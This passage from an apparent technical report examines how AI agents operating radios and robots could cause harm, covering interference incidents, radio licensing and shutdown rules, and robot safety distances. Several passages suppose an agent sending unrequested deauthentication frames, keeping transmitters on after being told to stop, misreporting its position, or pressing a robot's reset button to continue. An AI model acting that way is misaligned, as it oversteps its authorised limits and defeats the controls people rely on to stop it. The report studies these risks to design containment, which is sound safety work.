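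A similar disruption seems to have happened on the evening of 29 January 2026, when ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach reported losing GPS. One ship's reported speed briefly rose above 30 knots. According to minutes of the local harbour safety committee, quoted by gCaptain, the likely cause was a GPS test. Such tests are routine, but interference on this scale is rare, and gCaptain cautions that the data do not establish the cause.

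### False collision warnings near Washington

In early March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, received false collision warnings. Five weeks earlier, a collision near the airport had killed 67 people. The warnings came from a system on airliners that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), pilots received ten false instructions and abandoned three landings.

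The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false warnings to a counter-drone system at a nearby military site. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing the system on a frequency similar to the collision-warning system's, despite an FAA warning. The House letter does not make clear whether the system was being tested or used in response to a possible drone, or how long it transmitted.

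According to the letter, the Secret Service had agreed to a particular frequency range and a filter to protect neighbouring frequencies, and was supposed to notify the FAA when it turned the system on. The FAA concluded that the Secret Service had operated outside the agreed settings and had not notified it. If so, the limits existed but were not enforced, because the equipment could still transmit with the wrong settings. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reported the agency's denial while an investigation was still open.

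This case falls between deliberate blocking and accident. Whoever ran the system meant to transmit, but there is no sign that they meant to alarm pilots.

### Bluetooth pop-ups and an insulin pump

Bluetooth accessories announce themselves with short broadcast messages, and many phones respond by showing an offer to connect. At a hacker conference in 2023, a researcher used a small computer and a Bluetooth adapter to imitate an Apple TV, which made pop-ups appear on nearby iPhones. Someone later made a version for the Flipper Zero, the tool that Vesper lets a language model operate.

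Other people soon used the trick on strangers. Malwarebytes' *Meet the entirely legal, iPhone-crashing device, the Flipper Zero* describes how security researcher Jeroen van der Ham received repeated pop-ups on a Dutch train that October. It happened again around the start of December at Midwest FurFest, a large fan convention in Rosemont, Illinois. Fox's *Bluetooth, FISA & Backups* describes people there receiving hundreds of notifications, which sometimes made their phones unusable.

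One of those phones controlled an insulin pump. The phone crashed, and its owner could not change the pump's settings until it restarted. Fox reconstructed this from a social media post and the convention's chat groups, and does not report that the pump stopped or that its user was harmed. He had also heard secondhand of other pumps crashing and of hearing aids going silent, but he doubted that the hearing-aid trouble had the same cause.

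The sender presumably meant to annoy people and did not know that one of the phones controlled a medical device. The method did not limit who received the messages, because every phone in range treated them as meant for it. A demonstration in a shielded box would have kept the messages away from strangers, but would not have stopped others from copying the trick. Fox does not identify the sender or report when the messages stopped. Apple reduced the problem in one software update and fixed the crashes in another in mid-December, about four months after the demonstration.

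Fox, who is not a lawyer, thought the pop-ups broke no FCC rule because they hardly crowded the Bluetooth channels. The FCC's position against M.C. Dean suggests this may be wrong, since the forged Wi-Fi frames in that case, like the pop-ups, caused disruption through their content.

### Incidents caused by AI agents

A limited search of news reports found no radio incident caused by an AI agent. It did find software incidents and warnings. For example, *Panel* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel on liability for rogue agents, and *Trusty Warns Of AI Threats To Radio, TV Target Towers* (Coats, 2026) reports an FCC commissioner's concern about AI threats to broadcasters. The closest documented behaviour is probably the excess transmission power in the LoopHIL experiment, which had no reported effect outside the laboratory.

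The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such incident has happened. A person whose connection drops cannot tell whether an agent, an ordinary program or a faulty router caused it. The specialists in Portland needed hours to recognise an unusual signal in their own field, and M.C. Dean had kept the log from only one day of more than two years of blocking.

The older cases are still relevant to agents, because a radio wave has the same effect whoever or whatever ordered it. An agent that left a simulator's outputs uncovered would mislead the same phones. Auto Block is the closest comparison, since its software picked targets and transmitted without anyone's approval. An agent with the same equipment and an instruction to keep unknown devices off the network could easily do the same, even if its operator did not want to disconnect a bus.

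The comparison with AI agents is limited because Auto Block followed a fixed rule, as M.C. Dean had configured it to. An agent might send deauthentication frames that nobody had asked for, as a step towards some other goal. It might also do better than the rule, because a language model could recognise a bus company's name in the list and leave that network alone. None of these incidents tests either possibility.

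These cases also do not show how often such accidents happen. Nobody has counted the wireless tests that disturbed no one, and the known cases came to light under conditions that made detection easier: an exhibitors' supplier that read its router's logs, a hall full of navigation experts, and alarms in airliners' cockpits. A neighbour whose baby monitor cuts out for ten minutes would probably restart it without investigating. Agents could also make accidents more frequent by running many more tests, including at night, when a neighbour who traced the signal might find nobody there to turn it off.

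## Radio rules that limit, license and stop transmitters

Most countries already have detailed rules about who may transmit, on which frequencies and at what power. Some of these rules require a named person who can switch the transmitter off. As of mid-2026, the US rules for unlicensed, experimental and shared-spectrum transmitters do not mention AI agents. They still apply when an agent gives the command to transmit, because they govern the transmission and the people responsible for it.

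Fines come after the harm. M.C. Dean's system, for example, disconnected people for two years before a complaint brought FCC agents to the building. Approvals, licence conditions and expiring permissions apply before a transmission or limit how long it can last. Many of them depend on the radio's design, though, and an agent with a software-defined radio can change much of that design in software.

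### Equipment approval and power limits

A manufacturer that wants to sell a Wi-Fi router in the United States first has a laboratory measure its frequencies, power and stray emissions. A certification body then approves the model, and the manufacturer labels it with an identifier called an FCC ID. *Intentional Radiators*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), requires this approval. The FCC can fine companies that sell unapproved models.

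At 2.4 GHz, a US Wi-Fi device may feed up to one watt into an antenna with 6 dB of gain, for an EIRP of 36 dBm. The usual European limit is 20 dBm, which the earlier reach calculations used. Under the same assumptions (*n* = 3.5), the US maximum extends the reach from 99 metres to about 280. These limits therefore do little to keep a signal inside a building.

Other design rules make the limit harder to exceed. An unlicensed device generally needs a permanently attached antenna or an unusual connector, so that buyers cannot easily fit a stronger antenna. The general rules for unlicensed devices in the eCFR also prohibit any control within easy reach of the user that can take the device outside its limits. A manufacturer that obtains certification for a software-defined radio must prevent the radio from loading unapproved radio software.

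These rules work for finished products that people use as sold. Laboratory software-defined radios usually have a standard antenna socket and can transmit almost any waveform. Suppliers often sell them as test equipment and leave the buyer to obtain any licence needed to transmit. Even on an approved Wi-Fi device, an agent with a command shell may be able to change settings that few users would find, such as the country code that determines the permitted channels and power.

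The legal limit can also differ enormously between countries, so a tool with one fixed power cap cannot enforce both European and US rules at 868 MHz. In the LoopHIL experiment, agents had to transmit a one-milliwatt carrier at that frequency. In much of Europe, unlicensed devices may use up to 25 milliwatts there, typically for no more than 1% of the time. One milliwatt is well within the power limit, although a continuous carrier would use up an hour's allowance in 36 seconds. In the United States, the general limit for unlicensed transmitters at 868 MHz is an EIRP of about -49 dBm, so the same carrier would be roughly 80,000 times the limit. The 80 milliwatts that some agents produced would break the limit in both places if they radiated it outside a shielded room.

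People who build up to five devices for personal use do not need approval, provided they do not market them or build them from a kit. They are expected to follow "good engineering practices", since they may lack the equipment to measure what they have built. The exemption suits a hobbyist who solders a transmitter at home, but an agent that can design circuit boards could help many more people build transmitters that nobody has measured.

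### Harmful interference and the duty to stop

US rules for unlicensed devices define harmful interference as radio energy that endangers a safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts an authorised radio service. Even a brief signal meets this definition if it endangers aircraft navigation, but a single crackle on an ordinary voice channel probably does not.

An unlicensed device may operate only if it causes no harmful interference and accepts interference from other sources, including other unlicensed devices. If an FCC representative notifies the operator that a device is causing harmful interference, the operator must stop using it until the cause is removed. This duty exists because, as the FCC acknowledges in its rules, power limits "will not prevent harmful interference under all circumstances." The FCC also encourages manufacturers to use the minimum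 signal strength needed for communication.

The second condition leaves many bystanders with little protection. A neighbour's Wi-Fi router, baby monitor and wireless doorbell are usually unlicensed too. If an agent's approved transmitter accidentally crowds the channel these devices use while staying within its power limit, the neighbour may have to accept the interference. An operator who wants to protect these people needs a stricter standard than avoiding harmful interference.

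The duty to stop works only if somebody can trace the signal and reach the operator. An agent can unintentionally make tracing harder by transmitting in short bursts, changing frequency between attempts or working through the night. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough, since a script it started earlier could turn the radio on again. It is safer to cut the transmitter's power and withhold the device from the agent until a person has found the cause.

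### The ban on deliberate interference

Section 333 of the US Communications Act prohibits wilfully or maliciously interfering with the radio communications of a station that is licensed, authorised or operated by the US government. The FCC applied it to forged Wi-Fi frames in the M.C. Dean case. The FCC reads the section as protecting neighbours from deliberate interference by another unlicensed device, even though they have to accept accidental interference.

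A related section bans the import, sale and use of jammers. Violators risk fines, seizure of their equipment and in some cases prison. The import and sales ban works best against equipment with no other purpose, because an inspector can recognise it. It works less well against software-defined radios, which have legitimate uses but become jammers when somebody runs a jamming program on them. An agent can write such a program in minutes.

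In penalty cases, the FCC generally treats an act as wilful if somebody did it consciously and deliberately, even without meaning to break the law. An operator who instructs an agent to disconnect a neighbour's network plainly meets that test. It is harder to judge intention if the operator only asks the agent to improve a test device's connection, and the agent clears the channel by disconnecting everyone else. The operator chose to run the agent but did not choose the interference, and the FCC cannot fine the agent. Section 333 seems to be untested in such a case. The case against the operator would be stronger if the agent had done this before and the operator had left the radio attached afterwards.

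### Experimental licences and the stop contact

An operator who wants to transmit outside the ordinary limits can apply for an experimental licence. The conditions of these licences are the closest thing in US radio law to a containment plan for an agent.

The eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service* requires no experimental licence for transmissions that stay fully inside a shielded enclosure. An enclosure that leaks does not qualify, which is another reason to measure the signal outside it before giving an agent control of the radio.

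For a single project in the open, the FCC issues a conventional licence, normally for two years, or a temporary authorisation for up to six months. The FCC's *Radio Experimentation and Market Trials Streamlining Rules* (2013) added a program licence, which lets an institution run many experiments for five years under one authorisation. Universities with accredited engineering research programmes, research laboratories, hospitals and radio manufacturers can apply. A program licence works as follows:

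1. The institution shows that it controls the area where it will transmit, can manage a range of research projects, and has expertise in radio spectrum or a partner that does. It names a person whom others can reach at any time of day and who has the authority to stop every experiment.
2. At least ten days before each experiment, it posts a public notice on an FCC website. The notice gives the frequencies, maximum power, location, number of transmitters and measures against interference.
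3. Licensed users of the same frequencies can object during those ten days. If the FCC does not intervene, the experiment may begin without specific approval.
4. While the experiment runs, a "stop buzzer" contact must be available. This is a person who can "cease all transmissions immediately if interference occurs". The FCC's *Stop Buzzer Template* asks for the name, email address and telephone number of a primary and a secondary contact.
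5. Within 30 days of the end, the institution reports the results, including any interference and what it did about it.

Program licensees may not use certain protected frequencies, including those used by GPS and airliners' collision-warning systems. If an experiment could affect mobile networks, emergency alerts or public safety radio, the institution needs an additional plan for notifying the other licensees and, where appropriate, their users. The plan must also include a way to quickly find and end any harm, and another way to carry out vital safety functions during the experiment.

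All experimental licensees must keep control of the transmitter and be able to end its transmissions. They must use the minimum practical power and transmit only what their stated experiment needs. If they learn that they are causing harmful interference to an established service, they must stop at once and may not resume until they satisfy the FCC that the interference will not happen again. They must also suspend transmission as soon as they detect or hear of a departure from the licence's technical terms.

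These conditions would help with an agent, but each leaves the operator with a problem to solve. Only "persons duly authorized by the licensee" may operate the station, and the experimental rules define a person as an individual, an organisation or a state or local government, which excludes an agent. The natural reading is that the agent is part of the equipment and an authorised human operates the station through it. It is unclear how closely that human has to watch. The rules for experimental broadcast stations require a designated person at the controls unless the FCC specifically permits unattended operation, but the rules for program licences contain no similar provision.

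The ten-day notice suits an experiment with a fixed plan. An agent may revise its plan every few minutes, for example by moving to another frequency because the first was noisy. The institution can allow for this by posting a wide range of frequencies and powers, but that gives other licensees less idea of what to expect. A better approach is to post a narrow range and program the same limits into a check that the agent cannot change. Without that check, the agent could transmit outside the posted limits.

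The stop contact needs a switch that works without the agent's cooperation. Someone who can only message the agent, or who has to log in to a host that has frozen, cannot reliably end all transmissions immediately. The contact also has to be available for as long as the experiment lasts, which is particularly difficult at night. If nobody is willing to answer the phone overnight, the transmitter should be off during those hours.

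Bystanders also have to know whom to call. Mobile operators may well watch the FCC's website, but few people with a failing Wi-Fi connection would think to check it. Many experimental stations have to transmit their call sign in voice or Morse code, but an ordinary phone or router cannot show or play it for its owner. Program licensees may post their identity online instead. A notice on the neighbours' doors with the stop contact's number would inform bystanders better, although no rule requires one.

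The duty to suspend a faulty transmission can be met only if somebody detects the fault. An agent's log could show the correct setting while the antenna radiates something else. A receiver outside the agent's control can measure the actual signal and trigger the shutdown.

### Permission that expires

Experimental licences rely on a person to switch the transmitter off. In the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a US system for sharing frequencies between 3,550 and 3,700 MHz, base stations instead stop transmitting unless a remote computer keeps renewing their permission.

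The band's established users include military radars and satellite ground stations. Companies can buy priority licences for part of it, and others may use whatever is left. An automated database called a Spectrum Access System, or SAS, controls which base stations may transmit, where and how strongly. A network of sensors detects federal radar signals and alerts the database.

The Wireless Innovation Forum's *SAS to CBSD Technical Specification* (2016) sets out the exchange between the two sides, where a CBSD is the base station:

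1. The base station registers with the database. It supplies its position, antenna height, serial number, FCC ID and the owner's contact details.
2. It requests a grant for a range of frequencies and a maximum EIRP. An approved grant reserves the frequencies but does not yet allow transmission.
3. It sends a heartbeat, a short request to start using the grant. A successful reply contains an expiry time, and the base station may transmit until then.
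4. It sends further heartbeats to renew the permission before it expires.
5. If a protected user needs the frequency, the database answers the next heartbeat with a suspension or a termination. After a suspension, the base station keeps sending heartbeats and waits. After a termination, it needs a new grant.

In every case the base station must be silent within 60 seconds of the latest expiry time. No reply has the same effect as a refusal, only later. If *E* is the time from the last successful reply to its expiry, a base station that loses contact can stay on the air for at most

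*T* = *E* + 60 seconds

Google Cloud, which operates one of the databases, sets *E* to four minutes for base stations that use 3,550 to 3,650 MHz near a protected area. This gives *T* = 240 + 60 = 300 seconds, which matches the FCC's limit. The database must confirm within 300 seconds of a radar detection that the base station has stopped or moved to a free frequency, according to the eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*. Even a base station that renewed its permission just before the radar appeared and then lost its internet connection would stop transmitting in time.

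Where no protected area is affected, Google sets *E* to six hours. Google Cloud's *SAS*, an announcement to customers, explains that an FCC notice made this longer period possible. A short expiry time protects other users better but makes the network more fragile. In a forum discussion, *How robust are heartbeats to packet loss*, one network operator described losing the link to the database for 30 to 50 seconds. About 50 access points that were checking their grants at that moment went off the air, some for five minutes. This is one person's account, but it shows why operators might resist short timers. An agent's test transmitter has no customers, so a few lost minutes matter much less.

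The system works at scale. RED Technologies' *CBRS by the Numbers* (2025) counted 423,016 base stations with nearly 1.3 million grants on 30 September 2025. The databases must keep most of their records for at least five years, so an investigator can find out which base stations had permission to transmit at a given time and place.

CBRS also shows one way to divide work between an AI system and a fixed check. IEEE ComSoc's *Federated Wireless Spectrum AI* describes a commercial product that uses AI to adjust a network's grant requests, while the database still approves or refuses them. The performance figures come from the vendor, but the arrangement is sensible because a poor request from the AI leads to a refusal or a badly planned network and does not by itself put a signal on a radar's frequency.

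An agent with a software-defined radio can transmit without using the database, so the database's refusal to serve uncertified equipment would not stop it. Certified base stations need protection against unauthorised changes to their software, but an agent in charge of one could still cause interference by reporting the wrong position or antenna height, because the database would then miscalculate the interference. The rules require truthful information, and professional installers have to set up the most powerful base stations, but smaller ones may report their own position.

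The database protects only users with a priority licence or established rights. Other users cannot expect protection from one another. The heartbeats may not benefit a bystander whose equipment is in this second group or uses a neighbouring band.

Power limits in the band may change. The most powerful base stations are currently limited to an EIRP of 47 dBm (50 watts) per 10 megahertz. The FCC opened a review of the rules with *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024). Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reported that supporters of the current system were still arguing against higher power in May 2026.

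### Frequency coordination at 6 GHz

Wi-Fi routers that operate at standard power in the 6 GHz band must also check a database for the frequencies they may use, but only once a day. If a router cannot reach the database, it may keep transmitting until the end of the following day. A daily check is enough because the main users to protect in that band are fixed microwave links, whose positions are on record and seldom change. CBRS has to react in minutes because a ship's radar can appear off the coast without notice.

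An agent's transmitter is more like the ship than the microwave link, because its next frequency and power may not be known until shortly before it transmits, so a daily check would be far too slow.

In January 2026 the FCC created another category of device for the 6 GHz band, called geofenced variable power devices. They may operate outdoors at higher power than earlier low-power devices, according to NAPCO's *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order and Third Further Notice* (2026). CAICT's *United States* (2026), a notice from a Chinese telecommunications research institute, gives 27 April 2026 as the date the rule takes effect. A geofenced device uses its location to avoid transmitting on certain frequencies in certain areas. Because the restriction is in the device, it depends on genuine location data and on software that an agent cannot rewrite.

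### Who operates an amateur station when software runs it

Amateur radio looks attractive for experiments with agents because a US amateur licence allows home-made transmitters, many frequency bands and, in some of them, up to 1,500 watts. But a station needs a control operator whenever it transmits. The general provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amateur Radio Service* (2015) included this requirement, and it remains in force.

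The control operator is a licensed amateur whom the station's licensee designates as responsible for its transmissions. An agent cannot hold an amateur licence, so it cannot be the control operator. A human has that role even if the agent chooses the frequency, writes the message and starts the transmitter.

Whether the human has to be present depends on the type of control. Under local or remote control, the operator must be at a control point, which is any place from which they can control the station. An agent that prepares transmissions while a licensed person watches and can intervene seems to fit this category, as other station software does. Under automatic control, the operator may be absent, but only certain stations qualify, such as repeaters, beacons and some data stations. An agent that calls strangers on shortwave with no operator present would usually not qualify. The amateur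 rules also generally prohibit transmissions on behalf of an employer, so a company cannot use an engineer's call sign to avoid needing an experimental licence.

A remotely controlled station must stop transmitting within three minutes if its control link fails. That timer would not help if an agent kept the link working while the human was asleep. A more useful timer would stop transmission unless the person kept renewing it. WSJT-X, a popular program for exchanging short messages over weak radio links, similarly halts transmission by default after several minutes without action by the operator.

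### Rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British law is similar. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 requires anyone who uses a transmitter to have a licence from the regulator, Ofcom, or an exemption, and makes deliberate interference an offence. Ofcom exempts ordinary Wi-Fi equipment that meets its technical conditions. It also offers innovation and trial licences for experiments. In 2025 it proposed allowing higher-power outdoor Wi-Fi in the lower part of the 6 GHz band, controlled by a database as in the United States.

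In the European Union, national regulators issue licences, while the Radio Equipment Directive sets common requirements for products. Manufacturers can often declare their own equipment compliant in cases where the US would require outside certification. Since August 2025, most internet-connected radio equipment has also had to meet cybersecurity requirements, including one against harming networks or misusing their resources. These rules may make a consumer device harder for an agent to take over or misuse.

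They do less for laboratory hardware. The directive exempts custom-built evaluation kits that professionals use only at research and development facilities. It can also restrict radios to software that manufacturers have shown to be compliant, but only for types of equipment that the European Commission specifies in a further act. In both jurisdictions, a researcher who gives an agent a general-purpose radio still has to find out which frequencies and powers are legal at the radio's location.

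### How long a transmitter can stay on the air

The table lists the time limits side by side, which makes it easier to judge the objection that law comes too late. Each time is counted from the event in the second column.

| Transmitter | Event | Time allowed before silence |
|---|---|---|
| CBRS user's device | Its base station orders it to stop | 10 seconds |
| CBRS base station | The database orders it to stop | 60 seconds |
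| Remotely controlled amateur station | The control link fails | 3 minutes |
| CBRS base station near a protected area, 3,550 to 3,650 MHz | Contact with the database fails | Up to 5 minutes |
| CBRS base station elsewhere | Contact with the database fails | Up to 6 hours and 1 minute |
| Standard-power 6 GHz router | Daily contact with the database fails | Until the end of the next day |
| Experimental station | The licensee learns of harmful interference | None |
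| Unlicensed device | The FCC notifies the operator of harmful interference | None |

The time limits in the last two rows start only after somebody has noticed the interference and traced it, so these rules may allow days or months of disruption even though they look the strictest. The other rules do not depend on a bystander's complaint, and four of them cover a failed connection, when nobody can send an order to stop.

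However, these automatic limits work only in equipment built to apply them, and a general-purpose software-defined radio has none unless the operator adds them. For example, the operator can put a relay in the transmitter's power supply and have a separate computer hold it closed for one minute at a time. If the agent has no access to that computer, a crashed or disobedient agent cannot keep the radio on.

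A timer is still too slow to prevent some harms. In Carbajal and Akbarfam's experiment, forged deauthentication frames disconnected unprotected Wi-Fi clients in about 0.3 seconds, a thirtieth of the shortest limit in the table. The operator has to block such frames before they reach the radio or keep the test inside a shielded enclosure.

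## Safety distances between robots and people

A robot arm bolted to a bench has a much shorter reach than a radio. It can hurt people only where the arm, its tool, or anything it drops or throws can go, but within that space it can injure someone in a fraction of a second. If a robot walks or rolls, that space moves with it. Factories have dealt with this problem for decades, and their safety rules include a formula for how close a person may come to a moving robot.

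The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools, workpieces and program. Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots that share a workspace (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the editions and finds that methods the specification only recommended are now mandatory. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so the change matters mainly to companies that claim to follow the standard.

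### Keeping people away or limiting the force

The simplest protection is a fence whose gate has an interlock, a mechanism that stops the robot when the gate opens, regardless of its software's commands. For people who work beside a moving robot without a fence, the standard describes two main methods. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors monitor the space around the robot, which slows down or stops before it can touch anyone. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but must not hit or squeeze them too hard. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists a third method, in which a person guides the robot by hand instead of the agent steering it.

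The force limits depend on whether the body can move away. ISO's 2016 definitions distinguish quasi-static contact, which can clamp a body part between the robot and something else, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. The standard sets force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, taken from tables of pain thresholds. ISO expected these values to change in later editions, but Hartmann and colleagues found them unchanged in the 2025 edition.

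A force limit also restricts the robot's speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. If *F* is the largest permitted force, the spring can absorb an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

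Here *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the moving part of the robot and *m*ₕ that of the body part. Suppose the limit is 280 newtons, the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the body. Then *μ* is 8 kg and the robot may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half walking pace. A heavier load in the gripper lowers that speed.

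Besides the calculation, the new edition requires integrators to measure the actual forces and pressures and to assess contact with the face or head separately. Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra work to raise costs even for simple installations. They think separation will often remain the better choice for fast robots.

The 2025 standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. A slow, padded arm is still dangerous if it holds a scalpel or a hot soldering iron. An integrator assesses a particular set of tools, objects and movements, but an agent can write a new program for each request and pick up something that nobody assessed. The operator therefore has to restrict the agent to tools and tasks that the assessment covered, or put the robot behind a fence.

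### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before it and an approaching person meet. The standard calls this the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

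*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- *S*ₛ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
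- *Z*_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- *Z*ᵣ is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. The three allowances total 0.3 metres. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the last column shows the result with two seconds added to the reaction time.

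| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, *S*ₕ | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, *S*ᵣ | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 2.1 = 2.10 m |
| Braking distance, *S*ₛ | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total, *S*ₚ | about 1.2 m | about 6.4 m |

An installer can use worst-case values and mark one fixed distance on the floor, or let the system recalculate the distance as the speeds change. In the second case, it is useful to turn the formula around and ask how fast the robot may move when the nearest person is a distance *S* away. With a constant braking deceleration *a*, a reaction time *T* and the three allowances combined as *A*, the answer is

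*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *A*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

The robot in the example brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared. It may move at 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.2 metres away, and at about half that speed when the person is 0.8 metres away. It must have stopped by the time the distance is 0.46 metres.

More elaborate versions predict the person's movement. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that calculates how close the person and the robot would get if the robot began an emergency stop now. The robot can therefore keep moving when a cautious fixed distance would stop it. The calculation assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, so the allowance *C* has to cover any error in that assumption.

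The inputs also change over time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates a required distance of 1.90 metres for a similar case with a slower reaction and weaker brakes. When it allows for worse conditions, such as heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor, the required distance grows to about 2.86 metres. A person standing 2 metres away, outside the original distance, is then about 0.86 metres too close. An agent can cause such a change by choosing a heavier object, so the separation distance should assume the heaviest load the gripper can lift.

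Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest shortening the safety distance when the approaching object is not a person. Ordinary safety sensors can't tell a worker from a driverless cart, so a robot stops for both. In their tests, thermal cameras detected people up to four metres away. This would save time in a busy factory, but it makes safety depend on correct recognition, and the researchers note that clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. With ordinary sensors, misidentifying what is approaching cannot hurt anyone, because the robot stops either way.

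### Why the stop cannot wait for the model

In the example, each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres, because the person and the robot keep moving towards each other. If the robot had to wait two seconds for a model to reason about the situation, it would need 6.4 metres of clear floor, which few laboratories have. The speed formula would also require it to stand still whenever anyone was within about 3.7 metres.

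A two-second delay is realistic for a model that reasons in writing. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) timed vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One version took 76 milliseconds per decision without written reasoning, while another that wrote out its reasoning first took about 3,180 milliseconds. Adding the longer delay to the reaction time in the example raises the separation distance to about 9.5 metres, compared with about 1.4 metres for the 76-millisecond delay.

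Models are becoming faster, so delay alone is becoming a weaker argument. DualCoT-VLA's own design runs its reasoning in parallel and needs just 83 milliseconds. *TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model to reason in text but lets it choose its next movements without waiting for that text. This matched the slower method's success rate and cut the delay by a factor of up to 3.4.

Even with a fast model, a robot reacts more slowly than the model's inference time suggests. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured the other delays in a robot's control loop. Capturing an image and passing it to the computer took about 50 milliseconds, the model took 62, and the robot began to move about 15 milliseconds after it received the command. The model accounted for slightly less than half of the total delay.

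Many of these models also plan several movements at a time. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model plans ten movements, and the robot carries out the first five before switching to a newer plan. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports inference times of 150 and 206 milliseconds for two current models, in tests with steps of 50 milliseconds. Suppose a robot uses the faster model and carries out five such steps from each plan. If a person steps in front of it just after the camera takes a picture, 250 milliseconds may pass before the next picture and another 150 before the model responds. This delay adds about a metre to the separation distance.

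Reliability is a bigger obstacle than speed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition generally required safety functions to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition sets a minimum level for each type of function. To reach level d, a model would have to recognise people and respond in time that reliably, in every kind of light and clothing. Robotics experiments are far too short to test this. *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, for example, bases its inference time on 620 calls to the model, or less than 40 seconds of computing.

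The usual solution is a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safety sensor or limit, independent of the task software. Marvel and Norcross explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that an external system in the robot's workspace does the monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common version, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while both zones are empty. When a person enters the outer zone, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the person's distance from the inner zone, and the robot stops if they enter the inner zone. If the zones end 1.2 and 2.2 metres from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.7 metres away.

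The scanner works independently of the agent, so the agent can take any amount of time to plan the next task. The agent may also use its own cameras to keep the robot away from people, which should reduce the number of stops, but the installer should calculate the safety distances as if the agent did not do this.

The protection fails if the agent can change the zones or restart the robot. The 2025 standard requires an assessment of cyber threats and protection of safety settings against unauthorised changes, including checksums that reveal an altered configuration. After a protective stop, a person should check that the space is clear before allowing the robot to move again. Some installations put the reset button on a computer screen, and an agent that can operate the screen might press it to continue its task. A physical button outside the fence, wired to the safety controller, prevents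 this.

### Legged robots and the power switch

Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, because the motors lose their force and brakes hold the joints in place, even without a working computer. A magnetic gripper that drops its load is one exception, but an integrator can find and handle such exceptions in advance.

A walking robot falls over when it loses power. The Unitree G1, a small humanoid, weighs about 32 kg, and many industrial humanoids are heavier. To stand still, a humanoid has to keep measuring its balance and moving its joints, so its safe state depends on working motors, sensors and software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap", because ordinary machines are safe when passive.

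Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell to find out where the usual methods stop working. A G1 carried small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anyone crossing it) guarded the open side. A safety controller sent the stop command by radio, and the robot's own software then had to bring it to a balanced standstill.

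| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the safety controller | 4 to 10 ms |
| The controller completes its cycle | 15 to 40 ms |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, with a time-out of up to 192 ms |
| The robot's computer processes it | 5 to 20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, almost all of which is the time the robot takes to stop. That figure seems to be based on normal radio delays. If the delay lasts the full 192 milliseconds before the time-out, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 to 2 metres in 1.1 to 1.3 seconds, which is more than the width of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards them.

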